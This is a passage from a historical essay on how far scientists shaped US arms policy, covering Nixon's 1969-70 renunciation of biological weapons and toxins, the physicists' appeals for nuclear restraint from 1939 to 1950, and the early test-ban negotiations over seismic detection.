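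Low military value was therefore probably close to a necessary condition for ending the programme, but it cannot explain why it ended in 1969. The weapons had been of doubtful use for years. Meselson says that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the armed services to want them, yet Johnson left the programme alone. At $7 million a year, there was little reason to look for savings.

Scandal and pressure from Congress explain the timing better. Laird asked for the review because he correctly expected more criticism. A military procurement act became law on 19 November, the day after the council met. As Congress amended it the following year, the act restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of lethal chemical agents and all biological ones, according to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). Congress was making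 the programme harder to run without closing it. The Dugway accident probably affected the decision on biological weapons indirectly. It threatened the chemical arsenal, and giving up biological weapons was a way to defend that arsenal without losing much.

Tucker also thinks Nixon probably wanted to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War. This partly fits the minutes. Nixon, Laird and Attorney General John Mitchell all insisted on keeping tear gas, and Nixon intended to go on using it in the war. But nobody at the meeting proposed giving up biological weapons to quieten critics of the war, so the motive is plausible but unproven. The role of diplomacy is better documented. The British draft allowed Nixon to give up biological weapons without discussing chemical ones, and his order associated the United States with the draft's aims. Without the draft, he could still have closed the programme,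 but he would have had less to gain abroad.

The scientists' influence is harder to isolate because they advised roughly what the generals wanted. Participants in the July meeting had judged germ weapons useless and a few chemical weapons tolerable, and Wheeler eventually said much the same. An analyst could have predicted Nixon's decision from either the scientists' advice or the military's preferences alone.

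Meselson's central argument, that cheap weapons would hurt the United States, does not appear in the minutes. It may have reached Nixon in writing, since Kissinger presented the options from a written briefing. Tucker considers it plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" and hoped that renouncing biological weapons would persuade other countries that the weapons were useless.

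Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the announcement and asked whether his paper had been any use. Kissinger said that it had. According to the White House notes of the call, he explained that it showed "the outside and inside communities working together", and that opponents found it hard to mobilise because they had done it quietly. This isn't conclusive, since Kissinger was answering a friend who had invited praise, and in the same call he complained that liberals never gave the White House credit for difficult decisions. He also credited the paper only with helping to build support for the policy, which is one of the symbolic uses of expertise that Boswell describes, and did not say that it had changed anyone's mind. Guhin later singled out one of the papers Meselson sent during the review, which was about the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty that prohibits using chemical and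 biological weapons but not owning them.

Without Meselson, the science advisers' panel would probably have reached a similar conclusion, and Laird would still have wanted to separate the two arsenals. If Laird had sided with the Joint Chiefs, Nixon would have had to overrule the whole Pentagon on a matter he knew little about, and he might have kept some weapons or postponed the decision. Laird therefore has a stronger claim to credit for the November decision than any single scientist. But he was asking for something that scientists had spent years making respectable, and it is hard to say whether he would have asked for it without them.

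### The test of the toxins

The November order did not mention toxins, which fall between biological and chemical weapons. A toxin such as botulinum comes from a bacterium, but it is not alive and cannot reproduce. Nixon had just given toxins up if the government classed them as biological weapons, but the Army could keep them if they were chemical weapons. In December 1969 the New York Times reported that departments disagreed about how to class them, and on 31 December Kissinger ordered a second review.

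The arsenal at stake was small. Guhin told Kissinger in December that it included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a toxin that causes severe food poisoning. The Joint Chiefs considered only the second of these worth developing further. But chemists expected eventually to make toxins without using any organism, and the argument was mostly about whether the military could take advantage of that. The positions, drawn from the declassified papers, Tucker and Mahan's study and Meselson's recollections, were these:

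| Person or group | Position on toxins in the winter of 1969–1970 |
|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Keep the option to develop and stockpile them, however produced |
| Laird | Give up toxins made by organisms, but continue research on making them chemically |
| President's Science Advisory Committee | Continue research on chemical synthesis |
| DuBridge | Class toxins as chemical weapons and accept a partial ban |
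| Kissinger, at first | Partial ban |
| State Department | Full ban |
| Meselson | Full ban |

Nixon chose the full ban. On 14 February 1970, the White House announced that the United States would give up all toxins, whether made by organisms or by chemists. A formal order on 20 February limited any future military work on toxins to defence. Nixon went further than his scientific advisers, so the decision can't be credited simply to scientists. DuBridge had reasoned that biological weapons are distinct because they can reproduce, which is sound biology but favoured the weaker restraint.

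Meselson had tried to steer the government away from that kind of reasoning. In *What Policy for Toxins?* (1970), which he sent to Kissinger in January, he argued that the United States should not derive its policy from a technical definition. He first compared toxins with nerve gas, which the Army already had. Nerve gas acts quickly and passes through the skin, so enemy troops have to wear clumsy protective suits. Toxins often act slowly, and a gas mask is enough to stop them. A more poisonous toxin might reduce the weight of munitions an army had to carry, but the saving would hardly matter, because chemical operations in Europe would need only some tens of tons a day, while US forces in Vietnam were using thousands of tons of munitions.

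He then returned to the argument he had first made in 1963. Toxins might give countries without nuclear weapons a cheap way to kill whole populations, so the United States should avoid pioneering the technology. A toxin programme would also need secret laboratories at Fort Detrick and a production plant at Pine Bluff, and other governments would suspect that the germ programme had survived there.

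The last part of the paper dealt with Nixon's credibility. Meselson quoted a Washington Post editorial of 9 January, which said that the president "can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism". He warned that Nixon would lose the support he had just won if he pursued a toxin programme.

Statecraft introduces its interview by claiming that Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man". Meselson says that on the evening of the decision Kissinger looked for Meselson's paper, called Doty for a copy, and called again late that night to say that they had found it and that Nixon had chosen the full ban. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the only thing that had mattered to Nixon was the section on the president's authority and credibility.

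The documents confirm some of this. On 9 February Guhin prepared Kissinger for a meeting with Meselson, enclosed the toxin paper and outlined its main points, including the line about typhoid and botulism. Meselson's argument therefore reached Kissinger in writing five days before the announcement, and his claim passes that hoop test. But Guhin also suggested that Kissinger could respond sceptically by asking how Meselson would draw a lasting line between toxins and other chemicals. Kissinger's staff evidently did not think the paper had settled the matter.

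The only evidence for the last step, from Kissinger to Nixon, is Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him about Nixon's reasons. The president's travel record, which the interviewer had looked up, shows only that Nixon talked to Kissinger for about eight minutes in the early evening and then went to see a film. Meselson's memory is also imperfect. He remembers the Post asking in an editorial how the president could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism, but Nixon had not renounced nerve gas, so the argument would have been weak if the Post had made it.

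Even if Kissinger did say this, Meselson was not the only source of the argument. The Post had printed it thirteen days before the date on his paper, and the State Department already supported a full ban because, as Meselson says, it would look bad for the United States to want to kill people with toxins. Nixon could have read the argument in the newspaper and agreed with Rogers. The military also had little to lose from a full ban. Laird's deputy, David Packard, wrote on 12 February that the United States could not yet produce toxins chemically, so a partial ban would have protected only a research programme and the option of producing them that way later. According to Meselson, Kissinger remembered Nixon asking who cared about toxins anyway.

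Without Meselson, Nixon would probably still have given up the toxins the Army had. Meselson's paper may well have turned a partial ban into a full one. That contribution is important and better documented than his part in the November decision, but the evidence does not support giving him all the credit. The argument that seems to have worked was also political rather than scientific. Meselson had taken it from a newspaper, and he says he would normally have left such a point out.

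### From a president's order to a treaty

Nixon could close the programme without anyone's consent, and the Defense Department was soon planning to destroy the stocks, which by its own inventory included 220 pounds of anthrax. Binding the country by treaty took much longer. Nixon sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate in August 1970 with the understanding that it still allowed tear gas and herbicides in war. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the protocol but rejected that interpretation, as Kissinger later explained to President Gerald Ford in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The Senate did not consent until December 1974. Meselson had told Kissinger on the evening of the November announcement that he hoped the committee would go slowly until the war had died down.

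The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes, and was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. British diplomats had supplied the original draft. Nixon's decision made the United States an important supporter, because it could now ask other countries to renounce weapons that it was already destroying.

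But the convention has no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the November meeting, Philip Farley of the arms control agency had said that an inspection scheme would be hard to devise, and Kissinger had complained that the Geneva Protocol would be "another unverifiable arms control agreement". The United States had already given up its own weapons, though, so it lost little more by signing.

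The US government did not fully carry out Nixon's order to destroy its stocks of biological agents and toxins. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept 100 grams of anthrax and some shellfish toxin.

The Soviet Union broke the convention on a huge scale. It had worked on germ weapons since 1928, and in the early 1970s it began a major expansion, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Soviet scientists helped bring about the expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had technical standing and access to leaders, as Meselson did, and used them to persuade political and military leaders that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon. Insiders including Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, have described Ovchinnikov's role. He probably also wanted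 money for his field, which had fallen far behind the West after Soviet authorities suppressed genetics.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued. Wampler suggests that revelations about secret American work, including the CIA's stocks, were probably one motive for continuing it. The revelations may have helped to sustain Soviet suspicion, but the Soviet programme was already expanding when the CIA's stocks became public in 1975, so they cannot explain that expansion.

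The science writer Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker reviewed, regards Nixon's decision as naive and a great failure because of the Soviet violations. Tucker finds this much too harsh and thinks that many more states would have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept its own, though nobody can test that directly. A Soviet negotiator told Meselson that even an unverifiable treaty restrains governments, because some official will ask what happens if foreigners find out. The Soviet case shows the limits of this argument, since Soviet leaders had every reason to ask that question and still went ahead with the violations.

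Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, and Meselson joined the US delegation for one of the meetings. The George W. Bush administration rejected the resulting draft in 2001, saying it doubted that the measures could detect cheating and wanted to protect defensive research and business secrets. Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association, which he says assumed, without asking its members' chief executives, that the companies would object to visits. One of those executives, Roy Vagelos of Merck, told him that the company would have welcomed verification, but by then the United States had left the talks.

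## Nuclear weapons from 1939 to 1950, when scientists asked for restraint and were refused

Matthew Meselson had expert knowledge, a clear argument and a friend in the White House, and he got much of what he wanted on biological weapons. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had similar advantages. Some were far more famous and put their case to leaders in person, but their requests for restraint between 1939 and 1950 nearly always failed. Leaving out these failures would make well-connected scientists look more influential than they were.

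### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron hit an atom and released two more neutrons, those could hit two more atoms, and the energy would multiply. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for the money.

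The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 made the problem urgent. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, sent word to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that work on fission should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

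Szilard and three other refugees, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Victor Weisskopf, then organised a more serious attempt. They proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that editors delay printing them. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to withhold its papers. Fermi and Niels Bohr reluctantly agreed.

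Joliot refused because he believed in open science, needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact. As far as he could tell, the idea came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks Joliot might have found the idea more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to him. The Columbia group then published its results too.

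On 22 April the French group reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The report prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Weart's view that the plan nearly succeeded and failed disastrously probably overstates what secrecy could have achieved. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of learning about fission. An American news service had also publicised the possibility in February. A pact might have delayed the German project by some months, but German physicists would surely have had the same idea.

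In 1939 Szilard had taken his request to other scientists, not to politicians. When he asked the US government to impose secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves, and this time they succeeded. Szilard withheld a paper on reactors. George Pegram, who ran physics at Columbia, asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite suitable for a reactor. In June two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards plutonium without seeing its connection to bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them, and within weeks the committee controlled American publication on the subject. Germany was defeating France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence,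 who ran Berkeley's radiation laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

It is hard to say how much the silence achieved. German researchers measured carbon wrongly, gave up on graphite and came to depend on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet scientists did publish accurate measurements and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Aidinoff and Kaiser report in Issues in Science and Technology that the silence also spurred Soviet physicists, who took the drop in American papers on fission as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder to act.

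### Szilard's part in starting the bomb project

Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany and wanted the United States to build one first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter Szilard had drafted, which warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might develop atomic bombs. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* credits this letter with launching the Manhattan Project, but the letter's immediate effect was small. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, a veteran government administrator, which authorised $6,000 for research and did little else for two years.

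The large effort began in 1941, after British scientists reported that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the government's wartime research agency, took the report to Roosevelt and won approval in one meeting, according to Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021). Ord credits Szilard and his friends with the largest role in getting the government involved, but notes that the government spent over a hundred times as much in the project's last three years as in the three before. The British report would probably have led to an American bomb project even without the letter.

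By 1944 American intelligence had concluded that Germany never had a serious bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project that year, the only scientist to do so on moral grounds. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

### Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and soon learned at Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, how far the Americans had got. He expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb too. In a memo for Roosevelt, quoted in *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Bohr argued that only a universal agreement could prevent an arms race, and that countries would have to open their industry and military preparations to one another in return for common security. He wanted the Western allies to tell Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, about the project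 before the war ended, and suggested that scientists who knew one another could make the first contacts.

Admirers of Bohr got him meetings with both leaders in 1944. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, was hostile from the start. He already understood the importance of the bomb, having warned newspaper readers about nuclear energy weeks before the discovery of fission, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*. But he distrusted the Soviet Union, thought Bohr might leak secrets to it, and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined".

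Roosevelt was friendlier, and told Bohr that he agreed the Soviets ought to be approached and that Churchill would probably come round. But when Roosevelt and Churchill met in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which records their agreement and uses the British code name for the project, also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Roosevelt may have changed his mind under pressure from Churchill, or he may have been telling Bohr what he wanted to hear.

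Bush was no better informed. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained to his deputy, the chemist James Conant, that the president seemed to have settled postwar atomic policy without consulting the American advisers who had studied it. The only technical man present had been Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell, formerly Frederick Lindemann, to whom Szilard had proposed secrecy nine years earlier.

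At the end of September Bush and Conant sent their own proposal for international exchange and control to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Unlike Bohr, they were American, held high office and used the proper channel, but the policy did not change before Roosevelt died. This suggests that Bohr's unofficial approach was not the main reason he failed.

Nobody knows whether Bohr's plan would have prevented an arms race. Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943 and might have continued it whatever the Americans told him. Ord points out that the West would have lost little by making the offer, because Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets.

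### Protests from Chicago in 1945

In March 1945 Szilard, now at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote a memorandum on the bomb's long-term dangers. The CERN Courier recounts that Einstein wrote to Roosevelt urging him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died in April. Szilard then found acquaintances of the new president, Harry Truman, in Kansas City and got a White House appointment. Truman's staff sent him on to the South Carolina home of James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state.

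Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me". Szilard had also hoped to meet Roosevelt to discuss policy, and might have done so if Roosevelt had lived a few more weeks. Roosevelt probably would not have adopted the policy Szilard wanted, since he had already rejected Bohr's.

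The Chicago scientists also used an official channel. The laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, let James Franck organise a study of the bomb's political consequences. Franck was a German refugee who had worked on poison gas in the First World War. In the Franck Report of June 1945, he and six colleagues, including Szilard, predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race inevitable. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first.

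The report went to a committee under Stimson, which asked four scientists whether a demonstration could end the war. Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end it and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Officials who rejected Franck's advice could therefore say they were following the advice of other physicists. Von Hippel objects that the committee asked the wrong question. Franck's group was concerned mainly with what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, whereas the four scientists were asked only what would make Japan surrender.

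On 17 July Szilard and 68 others at the Chicago laboratory petitioned Truman. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) quotes their warning that the United States would be "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Truman probably never saw the petition. Secrecy limited the number of signatories, because most Manhattan Project employees did not know they were making a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote to Lindemann to ask whether Szilard had revealed secrets to the British.

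### The plan for international control

After the war Truman's government took up an idea close to Bohr's. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on international control. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, led its technical consultants, and Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas.

The consultants started from the premise that inspection alone would not work. Power stations and bombs need many of the same materials and plants, so an inspector at a uranium works would have to guess what its owners intended. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safe activities to individual countries. A country that then opened its own uranium mine would be in violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge motives. The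 authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and would not be helpless.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that countries which broke the agreement should be punished and that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing bombs first, and setting up controls later. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

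Baruch's demand about the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to object, and some of the scientists thought he had ruined a good proposal. But even the original version would have required Stalin to let foreigners run industrial plants on Soviet territory while only the United States had the bomb. After Hiroshima, Stalin had told the leaders of the Soviet bomb programme that the balance had been destroyed, and he gave their work the highest priority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that better policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946, and that success would have needed radically different historical circumstances.

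The scientists had more influence here than in 1944 or 1945. They designed the main option, and the president's representative offered most of it to the world. The proposal failed in negotiation, where American scientists had little to contribute.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb sets off the fusion of light atoms. Such a weapon can be made almost as powerful as its builders like. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that now ran the nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build one. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included Conant and Fermi.

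All eight members at the October meeting advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Six thought that the United States should never build it and could set an example of limits on war by refusing to. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their position depended partly on other countries, which they wanted the president to invite to join a pledge not to build it. The members also argued on practical grounds that nobody had a workable design and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with the atomic bombs it already had.

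Nixon's generals reasoned similarly about germ weapons in 1969, and his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, was one of the six who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The difference is that the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1949 wanted the hydrogen bomb and thought it intolerable that the Soviet Union might have it alone.

Other scientists were pressing for the hydrogen bomb. Teller had been working on the idea since 1942 and lobbied hard for it, and Lawrence went to Washington to win over officials and members of Congress. Neither man had a fixed position on restraint. Teller had supported Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939, and Lawrence had accepted Breit's in 1940. Fermi had opposed secrecy and found no alternative to bombing Japan, but he now wanted to renounce the hydrogen bomb altogether. Any account of what scientists wanted in these years therefore needs to specify which scientists and when.

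The commissioners voted three to two against an all-out effort. Truman then consulted Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, commission chairman Lilienthal and Acheson, who was by now secretary of state. The three met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By their accounts, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice.

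The split among the physicists made Truman's decision easier to defend but probably did not determine it. Even if Teller and Lawrence had kept quiet, the Joint Chiefs and influential members of Congress would still have been demanding a hydrogen bomb, months after the Soviet Union tested an atomic one. Most of the committee's members accepted the decision, and several later helped with the work. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, and the United States tested it the following year. Oppenheimer's opposition helped end his career as a government adviser in 1954.

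### Whether the scientists needed more power or a different request

In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report published by the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw a general lesson from the wartime failures: "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". They argue that fame, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough, because leaders can ignore people who have all of them. Langosco (2022), in a review with the same title, is not fully convinced by this strong thesis but accepts a weaker one, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institution they are trying to influence.

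Lerangis's own article in Palladium contains the best evidence for the weak version. Bush and Conant routinely ignored advice from outside official channels. Conant cut short a British scientist who urged him to speed up work on fission, and Bush told Lawrence that he could use the agency's procedures or be "utterly on the outside". Szilard, who was used to winning arguments among physicists by being right, never adapted to this. But Bush himself had bypassed the existing research bureaucracy to create the first version of his agency in 1940. The decision was Roosevelt's, so Bush first won over Harry Hopkins, the president's closest aide, and then needed less than ten minutes with Roosevelt.

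Bush's failure in 1944 is harder to explain in this way, since he presumably understood Washington as well as he had in 1940. One of Langosco's readers, posting as Ramiro, suggests a simpler explanation: Szilard and Bohr had a very hard task, and scientists succeed when their conclusions fit the interests of those in power. The requests can be compared by whether they reached the people who decided and what those people would have had to give up:

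| Request | Did it reach those who decided? | What they would have given up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Yes, through a friend of the president | A little money | A small committee |
| Bush's request for a full bomb project, 1941 | Yes, in person | Money | Approved |
| Bohr's proposal, 1944 | Yes, in person | Secrecy and a possible monopoly | Refused |
| Szilard's petition, 1945 | Probably not | A surprise attack on Japan | No effect |
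| Acheson–Lilienthal Report, 1946 | Yes, through an official committee | The American monopoly, in stages | Adopted with changes, then blocked by the Soviet Union |
| General Advisory Committee's advice, 1949 | Yes, through an official committee | A weapon that the military wanted | Refused |

Access to decision-makers does not explain these results well. Five of the six requests reached the people who decided, and the two that clearly got a government to act at home were requests to build something. The requests for restraint failed whether scientists made them through friends, in person or through official committees. Six requests to one government in a decade of war and rivalry cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that better political skills would not have been enough for Bohr or Oppenheimer.

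Another weakness of the strong thesis is that Truman was the decision-maker in 1946, yet his government did not get international control, because Stalin also had to agree.

Scientists also won one important contest without holding power. In late 1945 the War Department backed a bill that younger scientists feared would put even university research under military secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged Congress to pass it quickly. The younger scientists formed a federation, opened a Washington office staffed by volunteers, and found members of Congress and journalists eager to meet them. The bill stalled, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Groves suspected Szilard of writing, gave control of nuclear research and production to a civilian commission. Von Hippel counts this as a success for the scientists.

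This is a good counterexample to any claim that outsiders are powerless, though Burja and Lerangis could reply that one victory does not show reliable influence. The scientists' influence on Congress did fade quickly as public interest fell and most of them returned to research. Aidinoff and Kaiser add that the FBI and a congressional committee later pursued members of the federation as suspected communists. The act also made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone discovered them. The scientists had changed who controlled nuclear weapons but had not limited the weapons. The new commission went on building bombs, and Brien McMahon, the senator who had sponsored the act, became one of the strongest advocates of the hydrogen bomb.

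Szilard had more success later. He helped to found several organisations that brought scientists into nuclear politics, including a lobbying group, the Council for a Livable World. The political scientist Emanuel Adler considers him one of the most influential thinkers behind arms control, and argues that his influence came through people closer to power. The White House was still turning Szilard himself away in 1963, when he offered to carry a proposal on Berlin to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. McGeorge Bundy replied for President Kennedy that the idea was "characteristically original" but that he doubted it would be useful to deal with Khrushchev through Szilard.

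## The 1963 nuclear test ban and historians' dispute over who achieved it

In July 1963, the year the White House turned Szilard away, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It was the first major arms control agreement of the Cold War. Scientists had campaigned for a test ban, advised governments on it and taken part in negotiations, but most had wanted it to cover underground tests too. Historians disagree about how much scientists contributed to the treaty.

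### Fallout and the pressure to stop testing

In 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. Its fallout, the radioactive material that comes down after an explosion, caused an international outcry. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project ten years earlier, calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity. Gronlund says press coverage of his findings increased the anger. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling began an appeal to end all nuclear tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, and within months it had 11,000 signatories worldwide. That year Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell also founded the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately.

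President Dwight Eisenhower saw little security advantage in a test ban, and the Atomic Energy Commission had told him that fallout was not a great danger. His government would accept a ban only as part of a package that also ended the production of nuclear weapons. A commission official estimated that policing the end of production would take at least 3,000 inspectors on Soviet territory. Witnesses before a Senate subcommittee thought that 10 to 25 monitoring stations in the Soviet Union would be enough to police a test ban.

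The Soviet Union finished a large series of nuclear tests in March 1958 and announced that it would stop testing just as the United States was about to begin its own series. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, report that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had expected this and had urged the government to stop first, mainly for the sake of world opinion. Officials from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission replied that the coming tests had important military benefits. The president's science advisers, including the physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, agreed with these officials and wanted to stop later than Dulles did.

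Eisenhower instead proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect secret tests. Dulles thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to accept, but it did. According to Jacobson and Stein, one American motive was to neutralise public pressure so that the summer's tests could go ahead. This is close to what Boswell calls the symbolic use of expertise, though the experts' conference mattered much more than its sponsors had intended.

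### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Dulles told reporters that they would treat detection as a purely technical matter and that he did not expect them to need political guidance. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) shows that the selection of the American delegates was itself political. They included an opponent of a test ban (Ernest Lawrence), a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, the physicist James Fisk. The Soviet delegation, under the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a diplomat.

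Explosions in the atmosphere give themselves away by sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. An underground explosion mostly produces seismic waves, which look much like those of an earthquake. The experts relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes towards some monitoring stations and pulls away from others. In a weak signal, background noise can hide that first movement. The experts also had only one underground test to calculate from, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in 1957 called Rainier. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

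The number of monitoring stations, or control posts, depended on how small an explosion the system had to catch. Jacobson and Stein give the figures for the three systems that the experts discussed:

| Proposed system | Control posts worldwide | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | By a Western estimate, would identify 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% of 5-kiloton and 90% of 20-kiloton |
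| First Western version | About 650 | Would identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Agreed compromise | 170–180, including ships | Would recognise as natural about 90% of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few of those as strong as a 1-kiloton one |

The scientists could use physics to work out what each system would miss, but how much it was safe to miss depended on what a government could learn from a secret 1-kiloton test and whether it would risk being caught. Fisk suggested that the report describe all three systems, which would have left the choice to governments, but Fedorov would sign only a report with one. Fisk then asked Washington whether the compromise was an acceptable risk but could not get an answer, so the scientists made the choice themselves. Some of the Western delegates seem to have realised only near the end that diplomats would treat their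 report as a basis for negotiation.

The report estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from explosions of about 5 kilotons, and said that inspectors could visit the sites. It concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. The next day Eisenhower proposed treaty negotiations and offered to stop testing for a year once they began. The negotiations began on 31 October.

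This was probably the scientists' greatest influence on the test ban. Jacobson and Stein think that without something like it, the divided American government might never have negotiated. But it also meant that a few scientists with very little instruction had committed the United States to a particular control system before its leaders had agreed they wanted a ban.

### How the agreement came apart

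In the weeks before the talks opened, the United States carried out more underground tests. Measurements from these tests suggested that Rainier's seismic magnitude had been 4.06, not 4.25. The difference was well within the 0.4 margin of error, and the scientists who first briefed the diplomats did not think it very significant. But weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so if explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, many more earthquakes could be mistaken for them. The American estimate of unidentifiable earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more rose from 20–100 a year to 1,500. A panel of scientists found that better equipment and methods at the same control posts could reduce this to 300.

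Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, had meanwhile asked scientists at his weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to look for ways to cheat. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a large enough underground cavity would muffle a bomb. If the walls were far enough away, the pressure on them would be low and the rock would spring back instead of breaking. The seismic signal could shrink by a factor of 300, so that a very large explosion would look like a very small one:

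300 kilotons ÷ 300 = 1 kiloton

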